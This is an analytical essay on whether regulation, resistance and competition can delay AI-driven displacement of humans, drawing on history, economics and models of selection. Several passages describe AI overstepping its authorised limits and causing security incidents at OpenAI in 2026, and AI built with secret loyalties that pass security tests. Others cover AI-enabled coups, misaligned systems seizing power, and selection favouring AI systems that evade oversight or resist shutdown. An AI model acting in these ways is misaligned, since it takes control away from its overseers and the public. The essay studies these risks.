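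Her examples show that humans can fall far short of the best possible performance even without a time limit. They are less persuasive about running a school or a ministry, where nobody can score the answers and people disagree about the aims. Still, her objection weakens the historical argument where a risk estimate needs it most. Although past technologies are a good guide to AI that people have to learn and install, they provide little evidence about AI that could take over the installing.

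Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine whether AI could make the world economy grow roughly ten times as fast. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the pace of automation, and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified. They leave open how strictly governments will regulate AI, among other questions. The paper is about growth, but the same uncertainty applies to safety. If AI can broadly replace human labour, deliberate rules are more likely to cause a long delay than the ordinary slowness of firms.

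### When human approval is only nominal

Rules often delay AI by requiring a person to approve what a machine recommends before it can act. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in this kind of rule. They argue that having a human review every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves actions without really checking them or a less safe system wins the market.

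A radiology experiment provides evidence that people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about 20 per cent correctly, and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

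The radiologists could see the scans and were free to disagree with the suggestions. Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the scans that came with a false suggestion. The experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Radiologists may do better in real clinics, though the pressure of a queue could also make them do worse.

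Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to disagree with it. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, doctors who approve an AI's findings gradually become less able to notice what it missed.

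The formal rule can stay in place throughout, so an inspector who counted signatures in the invented hospital would find perfect compliance in both year one and year ten. The inspector could learn more by planting errors. Airport security managers do this when they insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage to see whether the screeners react. A hospital could insert 100 wrong recommendations into its system over a year, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient. If the doctors caught 90, their approval would be a real check, but if they caught only 20, the hospital should stop counting it as protection.

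Narayanan and Kapoor prefer other kinds of oversight, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, automatic shutdown when something goes wrong, and actions that people can reverse. These should be more reliable than routine approval because they don't require anyone to stay alert through thousands of correct recommendations. But the organisation must know where it uses AI and have decided what the AI may do.

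Many organisations don't know how their employees use AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of the business owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks when their firm has not adopted it. A company can spend two years on procurement while its staff ask a chatbot what to recommend without telling their managers. Those managers would report that the company had not yet adopted AI, and they would have no reason to plant errors in the chatbot's output as a test, because they would not know that staff were using it.

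## Judging organised resistance by its record

Most institutional delay, such as that in hospitals and ministries, is unintended. Organised resistance is deliberate, so in principle it could hold however good AI becomes. Some groups have kept a profitable technology out of use for decades, but others lost when governments sent soldiers to guard the machines.

### Two refusals that lasted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes firms that drop a product because it loses money, since they give up nothing.

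Human reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the genes of an existing person. It has looked feasible since 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol against human cloning. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys, born from 79 embryos. Yet almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child.

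Human cloning was fairly easy to refuse. Most cloned animals die before birth or soon after it, so the harm would be visible and would fall on babies. Few laboratories have the skills, and those that do depend on licences, grants and the good opinion of other scientists. Hardly anybody wants cloning, and it has no military value, since a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up and would fight no better than anyone else. The refusal has lasted without a binding worldwide treaty, which is impressive, but we can't infer much from it about a technology that millions of customers and every army would like to have.

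Nuclear power was a much stronger temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares France, which got 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, with three countries that held back. The United States kept its reactors but has completed only two that it began after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut the last one in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94 per cent of voters rejected it.

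These countries lost money and lives by refusing nuclear power. Suppose it replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under different rules, which would save $16 billion a year. Generating that much electricity from coal kills roughly 20,000 people a year through air pollution, whereas nuclear power would kill about 20. In Germany, closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit from avoided waste and accident risk was $0.2 billion.

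The German and American figures are good evidence that a society can refuse a technology for decades despite heavy losses. They are also evidence that refusal can be a mistake, so we shouldn't assume it makes people safer. Not every refusal lasted. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its law phasing out nuclear power, and Italy's government approved a draft law to allow reactors again, 38 years after the first referendum.

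### How far AI resembles these cases

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Refusal to pursue a technology seems to hold best when people see breaking the rules as villainous and a regulator can enforce them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well.

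Refusal can also reinforce itself. Reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. After about 1970, companies built fewer, so they learned less, and high costs became another reason not to build.

The main doubt about these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, but power companies can't charge them for it, whereas AI companies can charge their customers directly. A commenter under *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, far sooner than with a reactor. The commenter argues that this would make it harder for politicians to support strict rules.

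The table applies the conditions that helped refusal last. It separates training the most capable models from everyday use of AI because the number of people who would have to comply differs greatly between the two.

| Condition | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Training the most capable AI | Everyday use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to see | Yes | Yes, after accidents | Sometimes | Rarely |
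| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak military value | Yes | Partly, since a state can have bombs without power plants | No | No |
| Gains hard for one firm to capture | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The small number of producers is the strongest reason to think people could block the training of more capable AI, but it is weaker than it looks. A data centre that trains an AI looks much like one that updates a search engine, whereas inspectors can recognise a reactor early in construction. A participant in the discussion *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed* similarly argues that researchers can work on AI in private without breaking any existing rule, while nuclear and genetic research need controlled materials or human subjects.

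Optimists reply that ordinary institutions have achieved long pauses before. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials as examples, and argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists. A country willing to ignore a pause may also lack the ability to gain much by doing so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West.

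Even a refusal as strong as the one against nuclear power might not be enough if a single AI system could endanger everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied nearly his whole profession and announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison for three years. The taboo was able to survive his violation because a few edited children threatened nobody else.

### Machine-breakers and the British state

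The best-known resistance to displacement from work ended in defeat. In 1811 hosiery and lace workers in the English Midlands, who called themselves followers of "Ned Ludd", began smashing knitting frames. According to a History Cooperative essay, they carried out at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames. The government sent 12,000 troops and in 1812 made machine-breaking a capital crime. *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, puts the number of alleged Luddites hanged at 60 to 70.

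The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were larger. Farm labourers depended on threshing grain by hand for up to half of their winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one known machine and 13.6 per cent in the rest.

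That difference might have had some other cause, so Caprettini and Voth used the soil to isolate the effect of the machines. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew less on heavy clay. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, and in 1830 they had fewer riots, though before then they had been about as peaceful as the others. This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 riots caused by each extra machine. That can't be literally true, because the known machines would then account for more riots than took place (0.062 machines per parish × 6.5 = 0.40, against an actual average of 0.31). Most machines don't appear in the newspapers and surveys that Caprettini and Voth searched, so each known machine probably represents several. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

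The riots may have delayed technological change somewhat. The abstract of the 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The published article does not repeat this finding, so it deserves only modest weight. In the short run the state won. Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government later commuted.

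The economist Carl Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that before the Industrial Revolution rulers usually blocked technologies that replaced workers, because they feared unrest. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of the book, gives the example of Emperor Francis I of Austria, who stopped the construction of new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new machinery. Another review, the Society of Professional Economists' *The Technology Trap*, says the British government was the first to side with the industrialists.

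Frey gives two reasons for the change. A new commercial class profited from machines and had influence in Parliament, and Britain's rivalry with other states persuaded the rest of the elite that holding back technology would leave the country exposed. Both apply to AI today. A review of *The Technology Trap* in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* objects that Frey overstates how much technology itself shapes politics. The objection seems fair, since Austria and Britain could have bought the same machines and their rulers chose differently.

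Hardly any Luddites or farm labourers could vote, so they had few ways to put pressure on Parliament apart from breaking things. People who dislike AI have more options, because they can form parties, sue companies and vote out governments. On the other hand, Caprettini and Voth find that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. Resistance was fiercest where the loss was sudden and concentrated and people had nowhere else to go. If AI displaces workers gradually, it may provoke much less resistance than a sudden wave of dismissals would. Anything else that slows displacement may therefore also weaken resistance, which would offset part of the delay.

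### Leverage

Leverage is the bargaining power people have because an employer or a state needs them. Employers need workers, so each day of a strike costs them money. Governments need taxes, and several parliaments won their powers by agreeing to taxes only on certain conditions. Anyone who wants to rule by force needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will pass on orders.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called a general strike, which stopped trains, power and newspapers. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days without having been defeated by an army.

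Refusal doesn't always work, because leaders can replace the person who refuses with someone who obeys. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and the army cleared the city two weeks later.

A union can lose leverage long before any of its members lose their jobs. Suppose a strike costs a port $10 million a day and the union can hold out for 20 days, which lets it threaten a loss of $200 million. The port then installs machines that can do 90 per cent of the work in an emergency, but keeps all its dockers. The same strike would now cost the port $20 million, so it has good reason to refuse a $50 million demand that it would once have accepted.

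Countries that depend on oil suggest what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. It can use oil revenue to pay the army and buy support, and people who pay no tax have less to withhold. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect when a country's own oil income rose. The pattern Ross found may partly exist because many oil countries were undemocratic to begin with. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI, arguing that governments and companies that earn money from AI will have little reason to invest in people.

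The comparison understates the danger of AI in one respect, because oil states still need people to pump the oil. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, they cut off most of the Shah's exports, and he left the country in January 1979. A government whose revenue came from machines that maintained themselves would face no such strike. But the comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it, a delay is worth having, provided people use it to settle who will own AI and who can tax it.

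### Coups without soldiers

Soldiers' refusal protects people only while rulers need soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the paper that Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

- A head of state or a military commander replaces human personnel with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
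- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into systems that pass their security tests and then go into military use.
- A few insiders keep for themselves AI that far outperforms people at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until they can stage a coup.

In a coup of this kind, Kapp would not have needed the trains, the officials or the central bank's staff. The argument depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, which current systems mostly cannot. But AI would not have to replace all of them. A leader with enough machines under their control to hold the capital might only need everyone else to stay at home.

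AI systems could also be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders, because a system that reliably rejected them could not be frightened or bribed. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse and audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. However, an AI system's refusal would depend on whoever trained it, and one software change might alter every copy at once, whereas Xu's superiors had to replace their generals one at a time.

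A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argues that the dangers of human dictatorship and machine takeover go together, though some people might see them as alternatives because they would prefer a human dictator. Someone who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust AI systems with the means of seizing power and can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so misaligned systems could seize power for themselves.

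### Why threatened groups fail to combine

People who still have leverage need to use it together before it disappears. Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) presents a mathematical model of why they might not. In the model, a movement that wants AI to assist people without replacing them is split into m parts, such as artists, lawyers and drivers. Its opponents, who want unrestricted replacement, are split into n parts and are s times as strong in total.

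The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the odds in each battle match the strength of the parts. After each battle the front moves one place. The movement wins if it gets n victories ahead before it falls m defeats behind. Its chance of winning is

q = (1 − ρ^m) / (1 − ρ^(m+n)), where ρ = s × m / n

unless ρ is exactly 1, in which case q = m/(m + n). The table gives this chance when the other side is four times as strong.

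| Parts in the movement | Opponent in ten parts | Opponent united |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% |

Park and Tegmark prove that against a sufficiently strong opponent, a movement always has its best chance when it is completely united. Their specific numbers mean little. In the last row, a badly divided movement does fifty times better against a united opponent than against a fragmented one, because a single lucky victory over the united opponent ends the war, which would not happen in a real struggle over AI.

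The more useful half of the model is about whether members choose to unite. Uniting costs each member c now, say in strike funds or lost business, and victory gives each of them a benefit b every year afterwards. A member who discounts the future at a rate r agrees to unite only if

(b/c) × (gain in q) / (e^r − 1) > 1

Suppose that a movement split into two parts could unite, raising its chance of winning from 39 to 60 per cent in the middle column of the table. A lawyer who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would pay $1,000 to help the artists if victory were worth more than about $240 a year to her. If she discounted it at 100 per cent a year, victory would have to be worth about $8,000 a year.

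In this model, later victims fail to help earlier ones for five reasons. They may care too little about the future, underestimate how much they would lose, or expect to gain from being on the other side. They may think that defeat is certain or that victory is, and either belief makes helping seem pointless. Park and Tegmark give the example of an activist for artists' rights who struggled to find lawyers willing to oppose AI companies. They suggest that more lawyers might help if they saw AI as a threat to their own work.

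The model makes unity harder than it really is by letting any one member veto it, whereas real coalitions form without the people who hold out. It also puts each person on one side, though an illustrator may hate image generators and welcome software that does her accounts. The historical cases that Park and Tegmark cite, such as Napoleon's Italian campaign, illustrate the idea but don't test it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it fits the evidence from the Swing riots that people who can find other work are less likely to fight.

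Their best example of success is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers stopped work for almost five months, at a time when studios still could not make a film without them, and won significant protections against AI. Justine Bateman, a member of both the writers' and actors' unions, warned during the strike that it was the last time these unions would have leverage.

### What people slowed in 2025 and 2026

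American dockworkers also acted while ports still needed them to unload ships. In October 2024 they closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and in February 2025 they ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated port machinery, though employers may introduce partly automated equipment if they protect jobs. The contract delays displacement from work in one industry for almost six years but has no effect on what AI can do.

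Opposition to data centres could matter more, because AI developers need them for training. In May 2026 Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. But a developer that loses one site can often build at another, so these sums overstate the loss of computing power.

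Texas has gone further and paused approvals for connecting data centres to its grid. Such a pause delays sites awaiting approval but doesn't cut power to those already running, and developers can apply in another state or build their own power plants. If many states did the same for years, AI developers would eventually run short of computing power, and AI progress would probably slow.

California has banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban addresses the displacement of humans from decision-making, which most labour contracts don't cover, and it lasts until the state repeals it. But because it only applies when AI decides alone, an employer could comply by having a manager sign whatever the software recommends.

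AI developers made the decisions that directly interrupted AI development. After its own agents caused a serious security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month, after another incident, it announced a broader pause of training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, with no end date. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

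Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators may make AI safer, but neither promise requires a company to delay training its next model.

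| Action | What it slowed | For how long | Effect on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers' contract | Full automation of ports | Until September 2030 | None |
| Local campaigns | Individual data centres | Months, or permanently | Small so far |
| Texas's pause | New grid connections | While the pause lasts | None at first, possibly some later |
| California's ban | Firing by AI alone | Until repeal | None |
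| OpenAI's August pause | Part of its training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A short delay |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date announced | A delay while it lasts |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | No new date announced | None, since OpenAI still has the model |
| Amodei's appeal | Nothing yet | No period set | None so far |

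OpenAI paused because it was losing control of its own systems, and it can start again when it decides that they are safe, so this was hardly resistance to displacement. The pauses do show that a developer can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice. In this record, outsiders delayed the use of AI and the construction of data centres, but only insiders delayed training, and so far only for weeks.

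### More hostility and more use

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 50 per cent in 2025, with most of the rise coming by 2023. Over the same period, the Census Bureau's surveys of firms show that use has kept rising.

On one reading, public hostility to AI is shallow. People tell pollsters that they dislike it and then ask a chatbot to write their job applications, and their behaviour is the better guide to what they will accept. Park and Tegmark describe a race in which companies try to make people dependent on AI before the public can organise against it. On this reading, the companies are winning, and today's critics will defend AI once they cannot work without it, as GPT-4o's admirers defended that model.

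On the other reading, someone can sensibly use AI every day and vote to restrict it, just as a shopper can want supermarkets to keep their cashiers but use the self-checkout. Fear of losing a job is even a reason to learn the tool quickly. This kind of hostility would have little effect on adoption figures until a law or a union contract gave everyone a way to hold back together.

The second reading fits the campaigns against data centres better, because people have given up time and money to oppose the buildings. But many of these campaigners may object mainly to noise, water use and electricity bills, and might be content if the data centre were built in another county. A poll could distinguish them from people who object to AI itself by asking whether they would still oppose a data centre a thousand miles away, and whether they would accept higher prices or slower services in return for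 limits on AI. Elections are a harder test, and the US midterms on 3 November 2026 will give some evidence of whether candidates who promise to restrict AI gain votes, particularly from people who use it at work.

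## Testing whether delay survives competition

A country's restrictions on AI apply only within that country, and a union contract binds only the employers who signed it. For this reason, researchers who worry about catastrophic risk often give little weight to the delays these measures cause. They expect competition to gradually eliminate the delays, as firms and states that use AI freely outgrow those that hold back. If they are right, a preference for humans or a strict law could slow displacement today but barely affect an estimate that covers the next few decades.

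### From Vinge's warning to a theory of selection

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early version of the argument at a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought work on it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

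He applied the same reasoning to safety. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so people competing with one another would favour dangerous machines without such rules.

This does not hold for every technology. Bans on human cloning, for example, have not led anyone else to clone people first. Vinge's argument holds only if the technology offers a large advantage that a rival can capture. He assumed that AI would, which is plausible, but he did not estimate how fast anybody without it would fall behind.

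Hendrycks tries to supply the mechanism with natural selection, which does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: variation (individuals differ), retention (later individuals resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some kinds spread faster than others). Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three, because banks and armies want different systems, developers build new systems from the designs and data of old ones, and the more useful systems get copied more. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Microsoft pushed its customers towards Internet Explorer for years, but Google's Chrome spread anyway, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

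Hendrycks draws one conclusion from this about the people who use AI and another about AI itself. Suppose a company's staff check an AI system's advertisements for a year, find nothing to correct, and stop checking to save money. Later they replace their detailed instructions with a vague request for a new campaign and give the system a bank account to pay for it. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist this trend to "simply be outcompeted".

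He concludes that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A system told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

A reader can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, companies that relied on people could still lose their customers. Selfishness in AI systems mainly affects how dangerous the world would be after the delay.

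### How quickly holdouts lose ground

Hendrycks does not calculate how long this would take, but the simplest mathematical model of selection makes the calculation easy. Suppose a market consists of AI-led firms, in which AI makes most of the decisions, and human-led firms. The odds of the AI-led firms are their market share divided by the human-led firms' share. If the AI-led firms grow faster by g a year, their odds multiply by e^(gt) over t years.

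Going from 1 per cent of the market to 99 per cent takes 9.19/g years, because the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, and the natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19.

| Growth advantage (points a year) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 460 |
| 10 | 24 | 46 | 92 |
| 25 | 10 | 18 | 37 |
| 50 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

With an advantage of 10 points, human-led firms would still have nine tenths of the market after 24 years. People could easily conclude that they had nothing to fear, even though the odds had been moving against them at a constant rate.

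The advantage that AI gives firms today appears to be far smaller than any in the table. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years, or just under half a point a year. If AI-led firms pulled ahead at that pace, they would need almost 2,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent. The comparison is crude, because an average gain across firms is not the gap between AI-led firms and the rest. Still, current evidence gives little reason to think that competition will soon eliminate the firms that hold back, since that would require larger advantages than AI has delivered so far.

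There are decent reasons to expect larger ones. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. Firms that employ people must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules, and few similar costs apply to AI.

The table also leaves out switching, in which human-led firms copy their AI-led rivals instead of going bankrupt. If AI-led firms grew 10 points faster and 5 per cent of the remaining human-led firms also switched each year, the AI-led share would rise from 1 to 99 per cent in 38 years instead of 92.

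Many firms would be hard to classify as human-led or AI-led during the transition. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If such teams win business while their human members mostly relay the AI's suggestions, AI will be making the decisions in firms still counted as human-led.

### What a handicap buys

A law or a preference for humans handicaps AI-led firms, which might lose customers, pay a special tax or wait for licences. Both this handicap and the firms' advantage can be measured in percentage points of growth a year.

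Suppose the advantage of AI-led firms starts at 5 points and doubles every year, to 10, 20, 40 and then 80. The advantage would match a handicap of 40 points after three years and a handicap of 80 points after four, so doubling the handicap adds one year of protection. These numbers are invented and aren't a forecast for real firms, but the same pattern holds for any advantage that keeps doubling.

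The effect on the final outcome is smaller still. If AI-led firms start with 1 per cent of the market and their advantage grows smoothly, they reach half the market after 6.0 years with no handicap, 6.7 years with a handicap of 40 points and 7.2 years with 80. A law imposing the 40-point handicap would seem to stop displacement completely for three years but would postpone it by only about eight months. The handicap has most of its effect in the early years, when AI-led firms would barely have grown anyway.

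However, the advantage can't keep doubling for long. By the sixth year it would be 320 points, and AI-led firms' sales would be growing about 25-fold a year relative to their rivals' sales. No real business could hire, build or find customers that fast. The next table therefore assumes that the advantage levels off, and shows how many years AI-led firms would then need to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the market at different final levels.

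| Advantage levels off at | With a handicap of 40 points | With a handicap of 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | Holds indefinitely | Holds indefinitely |
| 60 points | 46 years | Holds indefinitely |
| 120 points | 11 years | 23 years |

If AI's advantage stops growing at 60 points, the stronger handicap protects human-led firms permanently, and even with the weaker one they survive for decades. If it stops at 120 points, both handicaps fail to protect them. So how fast AI improves matters less than whether its advantage ends up exceeding the handicap.

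The disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics matters most here. If many limits on AI lie outside the systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the growth advantage that highly capable AI would give a firm should level off while it is still modest. If AI can also do the installing, reorganising and selling, the advantage could level off much higher. Nobody has measured this advantage or the handicap that today's laws and preferences impose, so nobody knows which is larger.

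### Humans as breeders

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Hendrycks's paper in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen could not understand why he found a series of verbal arguments so convincing. Biologists and economists have plenty of formal models of selection, and Cowen wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion.

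He asked for a model with two simple assumptions. One is that humans select the AI systems, at least at first. People use and recommend the systems they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few of us want ruthless assistants, just as few of us try to hire ruthless employees.

The other assumption is that people can make contracts with AI systems that reward good results, as employers do with staff. In the standard theory, the right contract gets a worker who doesn't mind risk to do exactly what the employer wants, while a worker who dislikes risk does somewhat too little but usually enough to be worth employing. If AI systems did nothing useful, people would stop investing in them. Such contracts only work while the AI wants what people offer and can't simply take it. Cowen recognises that limit, since he applies both assumptions only to the early stages.

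Cowen's complaint about the missing model is fair. The growth formula doesn't answer it, because the formula takes the advantage g as given and he is asking what determines g. If customers decide which AI systems spread, g depends on what customers like.

Boudry and Friederich develop a similar objection in much more detail in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and killed those that attacked people, which is nearly the opposite of selecting for selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a minimal definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that only follow from blind selection, where nobody chooses.

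They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals because engineers can make large, planned changes, companies copy each other's ideas and, most importantly, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is still domesticated.

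Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some people breed vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning it copied itself without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

A system that already had selfish aims could hide them from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This answers Hendrycks well, but selfish aims could arise in some way other than selection, which Boudry and Friederich do not claim to rule out.

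They also argue that competition need not erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make it more dangerous.

Both examples depend on conditions that may be missing for AI. Passengers notice crashes, and aviation rules apply to every airline on a route. American companies almost stopped building nuclear reactors, so nuclear power is a poor example of a safer product winning in the market. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses than a reactor and even its designers do not fully understand how it works.

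Cowen, Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that competition will produce selfish AI by default, but they leave much of the question of delay unresolved. Even a perfectly tame system can replace an accountant, and it will spread faster if customers like it. People also select for what pleases them at the time, which may not be what is good for them, as the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest.

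### How economy, culture and state weaken one another's protections

A defender of delay might reply that companies don't operate alone. If competition pushes humans out of business, the state can pass laws, and a hostile public can refuse to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections will weaken together. Their case consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing about them guarantees that they always will.
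2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence shrink.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
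6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Rulers need taxpayers and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have depended on human believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

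Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, culture and the state could fail to check each other in the way people usually expect. One is that they can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same with far more money.

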